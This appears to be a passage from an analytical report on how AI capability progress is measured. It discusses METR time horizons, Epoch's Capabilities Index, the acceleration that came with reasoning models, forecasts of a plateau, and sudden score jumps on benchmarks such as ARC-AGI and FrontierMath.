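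| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes | 5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 7 |
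| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 10 |

The figures for Opus 4.6 show how little a single estimate can establish about the pace of progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Opus 4.5 at about five hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, and the interval for its horizon runs from about the same length to thirteen times as long. The low end would mean that progress had nearly stopped, and the high end that Anthropic had made more than a year's progress in that time.

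Saturation caused much of this uncertainty. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. For a model this strong, the curve crosses 50% near or beyond the longest tasks in the suite, so small changes in a few results can move the estimate a lot.

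Suppose a model has an even chance of completing each of 19 long tasks of similar length. Chance variation in which tasks METR includes would give the model's success rate a standard error of about 11 percentage points. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, the 95% range for the horizon extends about one and a half doublings in each direction, so the estimate could be almost three times too high or too low. This rough calculation ignores the information from shorter tasks, but it also assumes that the length of every long task is known exactly. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

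When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it therefore attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The phrase "at least 16 hours" means that METR could tell the model was near or past the top of its scale, but not how far past.

Some readers went too far when they dismissed the whole series because of its wide intervals. METR's first interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and a commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, concluded that there was not enough data to say anything reliable. A reply pointed out that many different curves relating success to task length still give an exponential trend in horizons. Adding more long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 also lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

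The intervals also overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between two models. METR calculates them by repeatedly redrawing task families, tasks and runs at random, which shows how much a model's horizon might change with a different selection of tasks. But METR tests all the models on largely the same tasks. If these happen to include unusually easy long tasks, both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 get longer horizons. The overlapping intervals therefore understate how confident one can be that Opus 4.6 is the better model. The size of the difference is much less certain, because it depends on the few long tasks on which their results still differ.

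### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next major update, which included tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite and others that were more open-ended. Horizons on the tasks with checkable answers were still growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

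A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the two faster rates from January of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Because METR had changed its tasks again, the new figure is not good evidence that progress slowed or sped up during 2026. It does show that the fast pace continued after the change. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending, but there was no sign of a slowdown by November.

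The working-week figure is not evidence of a jump either. A horizon of 12 hours in February that doubles every 3.6 months will pass 40 hours in August, so a model that METR reported at about that level in November was roughly on trend or a little behind.

The models did less well on the more open-ended tasks, which METR chose because they call for judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, which METR's researchers graded. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. It adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task,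 compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless a test can clear METR's bar without being useful. In Faisal's account, no model cleared the bar.

Whichever account is more accurate, models seem to have gone from clearly failing to close to passing within a year. But these grades have no natural unit, so nobody can tell whether the move from "clearly below" to "borderline" was faster than the one before, or extrapolate from the grades to predict when a model will be clearly above. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

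This limits what planners can learn from the 3.6-month figure. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and METR measures time horizons on the same sort of work. It is harder to apply to matters of judgment, such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data at OpenAI and Google that horizons in real work are far shorter than projections from METR's chart. If judgment lags behind, the chart will give too early a date for the automation of whole jobs. The chart also might not show a sudden improvement in judgment.

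### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time in the formula with a flexible function of it:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t).

The function f converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for AI. It can never fall as tasks get longer, but otherwise the data determine its shape. Every AI system has the same f and β but its own α. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line.

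The relationship between how long a task takes a person and how difficult it is for an AI system is close to a straight line over most of the range. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

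Nguyen and Fithian also built a fuller version with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test takers' ability and test items' difficulty together. This version gives each task its own difficulty, which can differ from what its length would suggest, and allows for similarities within a family and between repeated runs. To check both versions, they divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their models predicted better than a version of METR's curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement came largely from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which belong to the GPT-4 generation. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest ones all three curves were nearly the same.

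The trend seems to hold even though AI models passed through the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, just when progress seemed to be picking up. Nguyen and Fithian took the ability scores from their fuller model, which do not depend on converting difficulty back into minutes, and rescaled them to fit METR's chart. The rescaled scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is probably because METR's straight line draws on an AI model's results for every task, which limits the effect of the flat stretch on the fit. METR's chart thus seems to be a good record of growing ability at software tasks, even where its figures in minutes are wrong. The paper does not dispute the exponential growth.

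The flat stretch has a more worrying implication for the future. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep following a straight line as tasks get longer. If one-day and five-day tasks were about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could carry a model from one to the other, and employers would see a sudden change in the work it could do. This would be another case of a smooth rise crossing a practical threshold. If difficulty instead rose steeply over that range, horizons would appear to stall while ability kept growing. METR's curve would not reveal either pattern because it is based on a straight line.

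The human times are also uncertain. METR treats each one as exact and ignores failed attempts. ErnestScribbler corrected for both. Including the uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because a task that many experts fail is longer than the successful times alone suggest. A 47% increase equals only about two months of progress at the November rate, and even the 2.3-fold systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered plausible equals just over four.

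The doubling time stayed within 10% of its original value, which at the November rate means less than eleven days either way. ErnestScribbler identifies one possible bias that could change it more but can't be tested with the public data. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. If so, their faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and METR would underestimate the horizons of recent models relative to those of older ones. The true pace would then be faster than METR estimated.

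Reliability is harder to measure than the 50% horizon, and it matters more to anyone deciding whether to hand over a job to an AI. METR publishes 80% horizons, but its *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that they are not fully independent of the 50% ones. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope (β) of 0.7 has an 80% horizon of about 61 minutes. If a new version does better on very long tasks and no worse on short ones, the curve becomes flatter. With a 50% horizon of five hours and a β of 0.5, for instance, the new version's 80% horizon would drop to 44 minutes, although the model has not become worse at anything.

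Moss (2026) claims in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. METR expects the trends at higher levels of reliability to resemble those at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar to each other. If so, forecasters can use the 50% trend to judge how fast reliability is improving, but not to predict when a model will be reliable enough for a particular job.

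### What the series can show about pace and about jumps

Moss's main point is that the data does not settle the shape of the trend. Using item response theory, he fitted four reasonable models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and found that all four described it about equally well. Their scores for predicting data points left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them. The models produced similar trends for the past but very different forecasts. METR had found that an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, but that comparison ended before most of the fast growth. Epoch AI has since fitted competing curves to METR's data as well.

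An invented example shows how two curves can be close in the past but far apart later. Both put the horizon at 16 hours today. On the first, the horizon always doubles every 3.6 months. On the second, the next doubling also takes 3.6 months, but each doubling, past or future, takes 10% less time than the one before. A year ago, the curves differed by a factor of only 1.5, well within the error for a single model. Two years from now, the first reaches about 1,600 hours, or less than a year of full-time work, while the second reaches about 22,000 hours, or more than ten years.

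METR's data are fairly good evidence about the pace of progress within the period they cover. Many models contribute to the trend, so an error in one of them has little effect on the estimated pace, and a uniform error in all of them has none. Since 2023 or 2024, horizons on software tasks have doubled roughly every three to four and a half months, clearly faster than the earlier rate of once every seven months. This looks like a change in the trend's slope, and it had lasted until at least November 2026. The range of estimates is still wide for planning. Over the two years it might take to build a defence, horizons would grow about 48-fold if they doubled every 131 days, and about 300-fold if they doubled every 89 days.

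A single jump is much harder to detect because the evidence comes from only one or two models. A model that suddenly doubled the horizon would be one doubling time ahead of the trend, or 3.6 months at the latest rate. Every interval in the table of models is wider than that. METR also has the fewest suitable tasks for the newest model, so the measurement is weakest when a warning would be most useful. Later models could confirm a jump by staying above the old trend line, but that would take months.

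METR also cannot test every important release, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record. In May 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. If a tester skips a model, two ordinary improvements can look like one large one. Changing the test tasks can have a similar effect. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% when METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, although the model had not changed.

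A very large jump, such as a tenfold one, should still be visible in the series, but smaller jumps might not be. Before 2025, ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that greatly expanding reinforcement learning might bring horizons to eight hours by August of that year. That did not happen, and ryan_greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had involved no very large jumps. METR's original interval for GPT-5 ended at 4 hours 41 minutes, which seemed to rule out eight hours comfortably, but the interval for the same model on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks ends at exactly eight hours.

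## Composite indices and the change of pace that came with reasoning models

METR's task suite is mostly software work, and the strongest models of 2026 have reached the top of it. A composite index partly avoids both problems because it pools many benchmarks and can add harder ones as older ones saturate. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rates model ability on a single scale. It provides much of the evidence that progress sped up in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared.

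### How the index puts many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmark scores are hard to compare directly because few models are tested on the same benchmarks, and 60% on a hard test may reflect more ability than 90% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score.

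Their method is a form of item response theory, the technique that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar capability well, but only over a narrow range.

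The formula can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on the easy test, so its capability is 10 points above that test's difficulty. Model B scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model C takes both and scores 88% and 27%, which puts its capability 20 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 30 points harder than the easy one, and B is 20 points more capable than A.

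Epoch fits all these numbers at once and reports a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't require ability to rise over time, let alone in a straight line.

### What one point means, and the objection to the axis

The ECI has no natural zero or unit. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

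The effect of one ECI point on a test score depends on the test. WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so one more ECI point adds about two percentage points to a score near 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so one more ECI point adds about five percentage points. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

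Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. A highly specialised model may get a low ECI score even if it is very good in its own field.

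*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) rejects the claim of linearity. A thermometer has equal intervals because one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat, but nobody has found such a unit for AI ability. The ECI gets its intervals from the S-shaped curve in its formula, and that curve is a conventional choice. Other curves can fit benchmark data just as well and would space the models differently. Without the assumption that every benchmark follows the same shape of curve, the data would show only which models are better, not by how much.

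Lewis therefore sees the nearly straight line of the ECI and the exponential curve of METR's horizons as much the same trend plotted on different vertical axes. The upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks very different on the two scales. It raised the horizon from 293 to 719 minutes, which measured in hours is a larger gain than all previous AI progress combined. On the ECI it was a gain of five points, or about four months of progress at the recent pace.

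This objection rules out some common claims, such as that AI ability in general is growing exponentially or in a straight line. It is less of a problem for comparisons over time. Smoothly stretching the axis can bend a straight line into a curve, but it cannot create or remove a sharp corner. It also doesn't change how long one group of models took to reach a level that another had already reached. A planner can therefore use the ECI to judge whether the pace changed, provided that changes in the benchmarks did not create a corner of their own.

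### How training on checkable answers produced reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Users had already found that language models did better when prompted to work step by step. OpenAI trained o1 to do this by reinforcement learning.

In this kind of training, the developer gives the model a problem with a known answer, such as a competition mathematics question, and has it write out many solutions in full. A program checks the final answers, and training then makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. In one common method, each attempt scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and its reward is that score minus the group average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a reward of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 fail, every reward is zero and the model learns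 nothing from that problem. The method therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds some of the time.

Because the training needs so many automatic checks, it suits mathematics and code better than matters of judgment. Epoch AI notes that the measures that showed an acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, and that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

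Reasoning models also use more computing power per question because they write out long reasoning before answering. Epoch therefore uses "reasoning" as shorthand for several changes that came within a few months of each other: the written reasoning, the extra computing power used to answer, and more reinforcement learning after pre-training. Researchers cannot separate the effects of these changes using the benchmark record.

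### Epoch's tests for a change of pace

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues first looked for an acceleration. They fitted two joined straight lines to the record scores, using the join date that gave the best fit. The lines met in April 2024, and the second was 1.95 times as steep as the first, just short of the twofold change they had set as their threshold for detection.

Epoch AI then repeated the exercise on the ECI scale with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. Of the 5,000 dates it tried for the join between the two lines, 8 April 2024 fit best, with a pace of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. To see how far this depended on particular models, Epoch drew 2,000 new samples from the data at random. Two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of them, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. The 90% interval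 for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date was March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

These results favour a change of pace, but they come from comparing only two shapes. A smoothly accelerating curve, which Epoch had not tried, might have fitted just as well. In April 2026 Epoch fitted eight shapes to four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from version 2 of WeirdML. The shapes ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

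Epoch judged each shape by how well it predicted later scores. It fitted the curve to the early data, measured the error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between record-setting models so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

On the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, the best predictor was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the data cannot determine the exact rate of growth. The result is also more useful for describing the past than for forecasting, because nobody could have drawn the second line before the first reasoning models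 existed.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and does not allow outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

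Epoch AI updated the ECI result in September 2026. Since September 2024 the record among reasoning models had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. If five points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, the same as the 131 days METR found for models released since 2023.

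On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, an initial jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. By the end of February 2025 the gap had grown to 8.3 points, or nearly 16 months, which suggests that progress also became faster after the jump. These figures are rough because each line is uncertain by several points either way.

The jump is smaller when measured by how long non-reasoning models took to catch up, which does not depend on the spacing of the axis. GPT-4.5, the first non-reasoning model to beat o1-mini, came out five and a half months after it.

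Researchers can express such a gain as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Ho and colleagues estimated how capability rises with compute in three families of Meta's Llama models. Converted to the ECI scale, the average across the families is about nine points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the gap between the lines was equivalent to about a threefold increase in training compute in September 2024 and an eightfold increase by February 2025. The three families gave quite different results, and the February figure could be anywhere from sixfold to 18-fold. The calculation leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer.

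Training compute usually grows fivefold a year, so an eightfold gain equals about 15 months of scaling. Reasoning was a large advance, but the wider industry could have matched this first gain by building bigger models for another year or so. The lasting change in the rate of progress matters more to anyone planning several years ahead.

### Whether reasoning models caused the change

Epoch's best date for the break, April 2024, is five months before o1-preview, and even the latest date in its 90% interval is more than three weeks before. Taken literally, this would mean that the acceleration began before its supposed cause. (The same analysis put the break in METR's series in October 2024, with a speed-up of only 40%.)

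The early date may come from Epoch's method, which required the two lines to meet at the break, so they could change direction but not jump. If scores jump upward and then climb faster, joined lines can fit the data closely only by turning upward before the jump. The two separate lines from September 2026 cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out. One would therefore expect a break date around the spring of 2024 even if nothing had changed until September 2024.

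The scores of non-reasoning models are harder to explain away. In February 2024, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4's record by only 0.3 points, almost a year after GPT-4's release. Over the following year, the best score by a non-reasoning model rose by 11 points. The figure of 6 points a year therefore averages a year when the record hardly moved and a year when it rose almost as fast as it has since.

Perhaps GPT-4 was so far ahead that rivals needed a year to catch up, and the apparent standstill was the result of that earlier jump. Or perhaps heavier use of reinforcement learning had begun to improve models that did not yet write out long reasoning. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. In any of these cases, comparing 14 points with 6 overstates how much of the speed-up came from reasoning models.

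Lewis suspects that the benchmarks caused part of the speedup. Test designers released many new benchmarks from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills reasoning models are best at. On average, these newer tests separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The slope in Epoch's formula is meant to correct for this, but it does so properly only if every benchmark follows the same shape of curve. If the correction is incomplete, steady progress could appear to speed up once the newer tests dominate the index.

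METR's results may have the same problem. Its suite combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and models were moving from the first set to the second around the time of the apparent speed-up. If Lewis is right, the agreement between METR and the ECI is weaker evidence than it seems, because both switched to tests of reasoning just as reasoning models arrived.

Lewis's explanation and Epoch's both predict the lack of acceleration on WeirdML, which is a single test. On Lewis's account, there was no acceleration because the test stayed the same, and on Epoch's, because developers did not train for it. Distinguishing between them would require an unchanged test of mathematics or programming that covers both periods, but most tests that GPT-4 could attempt are now too easy.

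Lewis calls this case "far from conclusive". It is a reason to doubt the exact size of the speed-up and whether the speed-up extends to all kinds of work. It is less persuasive as an explanation for the whole change, because o1 and its successors outscored ordinary models released at the same time on the same kinds of test.

### The prediction that progress would level off

If one new technology produced the faster pace, progress should slow when that technology runs out of easy gains. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turned this idea into a model, which they fitted to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting AI systems:

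horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Here "base" is the quality of the underlying model and "reasoning" is the quality of its reasoning training, which is zero for a model without any. Each follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Because the two multiply, a new technology can keep total growth looking exponential as an old one levels off. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of such staggered curves grows exponentially at first, then slows, and finally levels off unless another technology arrives.

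An S-shaped curve stops accelerating at its inflection point, where it has reached half its final height. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then dropped below it. Ge and colleagues also fitted one S-shaped curve to the whole series and found an inflection point that had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

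The two-technology model had a lower average error than METR's exponential, but this is weak evidence for it. Ge and colleagues tested both on the data they had used to fit them, and their model has more adjustable parameters. They also measured error in minutes, so a 20% miss for an AI model with a horizon of two and a half hours counts far more than a 100% miss for one with a horizon of five minutes. The score therefore depends almost entirely on a few AI models from 2025. They acknowledge that the comparison is not rigorous and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to produce their own forecast.

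Measurements soon exceeded the limit implied by the single curve. The best horizons in mid-2025 were about 1.5 to 2.25 hours. If that was half the curve's final height, horizons should not have gone much beyond four hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, was 12 hours, and even the bottom of its range was above five.

The two-technology model held up a little longer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, three days after the predicted inflection point for reasoning, and it set an ECI record of 162.5. No model had beaten it by mid-August. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both came within about a point and a half of the record, while the trend line rose to two points above it. Someone watching the index that summer could reasonably have thought the plateau had begun.

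Progress had not slowed by November. METR's time horizons on checkable tasks were still doubling every 3.6 months, and the ECI record had risen by more than 11 points since June. Under the two-technology model, the reasoning component could at most double after its inflection point, and the base component had passed its own inflection point more than 18 months earlier. One doubling of the time horizon corresponds to only about five ECI points.

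Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only if no new breakthrough arrived, and they could reply that one has. Their general point could still hold, because a long exponential may well consist of many technologies that each plateau. But without a way to predict when the next breakthrough will come, planners cannot use the model to date a slowdown.

### Frequent new leaders and the record of November 2026

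GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and the next longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the gains from one leader to the next have been smaller than those that came with GPT-4 and the first reasoning models.

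In Epoch's September data, 13 reasoning models set records up to June 2026, and their median gain over the previous record was about two points, or less than two months of progress. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by about seven points. The table compares some of these records with Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, which rises 14.2 points a year.

| Model | Released | ECI | Line on that date | Months ahead of the line |
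|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 | −0.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | 5.2 |

All 13 were less than two months from the line. This is partly because Epoch fitted the line to these same models, but public progress still came in small, regular steps for almost two years. For someone preparing for new abilities, that is close to the best case under a fast trend. However, the steps depend on companies' choices as well as on the technology. If a company released nothing for six months and then released its best model, the public record would jump, whereas the same gains released in small upgrades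 would look smooth.

Claude Fable 5.2 broke the pattern with the largest single step since o1. Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists improvements in areas such as coding, reasoning and vision. Two days later, Epoch's newsletter reported a score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. In September, Epoch had extended its line and given a 90% range of about 164 to 174 for a new record at that date, so Fable 5.2's score was at the top of the range.

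A score five months ahead of trend is surprising, but not extremely so. It is less likely to be a fluke of one model's testing, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. However, both scores depend on the mix of benchmarks, so they share a source of error. Epoch had added 22 benchmarks to its collection by early July and used seven of the latest in the index. It re-estimates every model's score each time it updates the data, so the September line may not be on exactly the same scale as the November record.

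Simulations by Ho and colleagues suggest that their method could detect a doubling of the index's pace within two or three months in moderately noisy data. But when they simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A single reported acceleration is therefore a reason to look at other evidence, but isn't enough to justify rewriting a plan.

The new record also does not mean that these models can take over whole jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two leaders and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

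By early December 2026, nobody could tell whether Fable 5.2 was a one-time jump or the start of a steeper trend. The record rose by 11.5 points in the five months after Fable 5, about twice the pace of the trend, but that period starts just before a quiet summer and ends on a record. If the trend has steepened, new leaders in 2027 should pull further ahead of the September line rather than stay about five months ahead of it.

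## Sudden rises on single benchmarks and in mathematics

The ECI record climbed in small steps for almost two years, while scores on some individual tests went from single digits to near-perfect within a year. Both can happen at once because a steady rise in ability can produce a sudden rise in a test score. The individual tests get most of the publicity, which gives the impression that AI progress comes in leaps.

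### How steady ability produces a sudden score

In Epoch AI's formula, a score depends on the gap between a model's capability and a test's difficulty, multiplied by the test's slope. With an illustrative slope of 0.3 per index point, a model 8 points below the test's difficulty scores 1 / (1 + e^2.4), or about 8%. If capability rises by 15 points a year, close to the recent pace of the ECI, the model's successor a year later is 7 points above the difficulty and scores 1 / (1 + e^−2.1), or about 89%.

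| Month | −12 | −6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability minus difficulty | −23 | −15.5 | −8 | −4.25 | −0.5 | 3.25 | 7 | 14.5 |
| Expected score | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 22% | 46% | 73% | 89% | 99% |

In the table, only the score accelerates. If a company releases one model at month 0 and the next at month 12, the public sees the score jump from 8% to 89% at once. The disputed emergent abilities of earlier language models were abrupt partly because of a similar effect.

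On a test with a slope of 0.1, the same 15 points would raise a model's score only from 31% to 67%. At the 6 points a year that Epoch found for non-reasoning models, the rise from 8% to 89% would take two and a half years.

Very low scores are therefore more useful for prediction than they look. In this example, the log-odds of success rise by 2.25 every six months. Someone who saw scores of 0.9% and then 8% could have predicted 46% six months later. But 0.9% is hard to distinguish from zero on a test with 100 questions, and the prediction works only if ability keeps rising at the same rate.

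### ARC-AGI-1 and the cost of o3's score

In December 2024 OpenAI presented an early version of its reasoning model o3, which scored far higher than any earlier language model on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in this test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that links the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a report by ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. On 100 private tasks, o3 scored 75.7%.

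Epoch estimates a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, so a rise from 5% to 75.7% corresponds to a gain of about 19 points on the ECI. GPT-4o had come out seven months before the 75.7% result, and even at 14 points a year, the ECI record would have risen by about eight points in that time. By this rough estimate, general progress explains less than half of the rise in the ARC-AGI score.

Some of the remainder is probably specific to the test. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. Computation at test time also helped. Even in the cheaper of two configurations, o3 made six attempts at each task and produced about 56,000 tokens per attempt.

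The more expensive configuration made 1,024 attempts, used 172 times as much computing power and scored 87.5%. At the same slope, the extra 12 percentage points equal about four index points, or just over three months of progress. ARC Prize later estimated that the cost per task rose from $26 to $4,560. A person would solve the same puzzles for about $5 each.

Intermediate systems filled part of the gap. OpenAI's o1 had already scored well above GPT-4o, and software built for the puzzles had done better than either. Brute-force search had reached up to 50% years earlier, and a combination of public competition entries that used little computing power could score 81% on another private set. The abrupt change was in general-purpose language models, which is why ARC Prize called it a "genuine breakthrough."

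ARC Prize later explained that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, so nobody outside the company could buy the December 2024 result. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro became the first model to pass 90%, in December 2025, at $11.65 per task. The price of a comparable score had fallen nearly 400-fold in a year, though it was still more than twice what a person would charge.

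### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems that usually take a research mathematician hours, and sometimes days, to solve. Models can run Python code, and a program checks their final answers. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in November 2024, six leading models each solved less than 2% of the problems.

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, came later. The website AI World put the best Tier 4 score in 2025 at 6.3%, by OpenAI's o4-mini, when most leading models scored zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro reached 13% in October 2025, one problem ahead of its nearest rival. Epoch AI also reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model's score as 98% in September.

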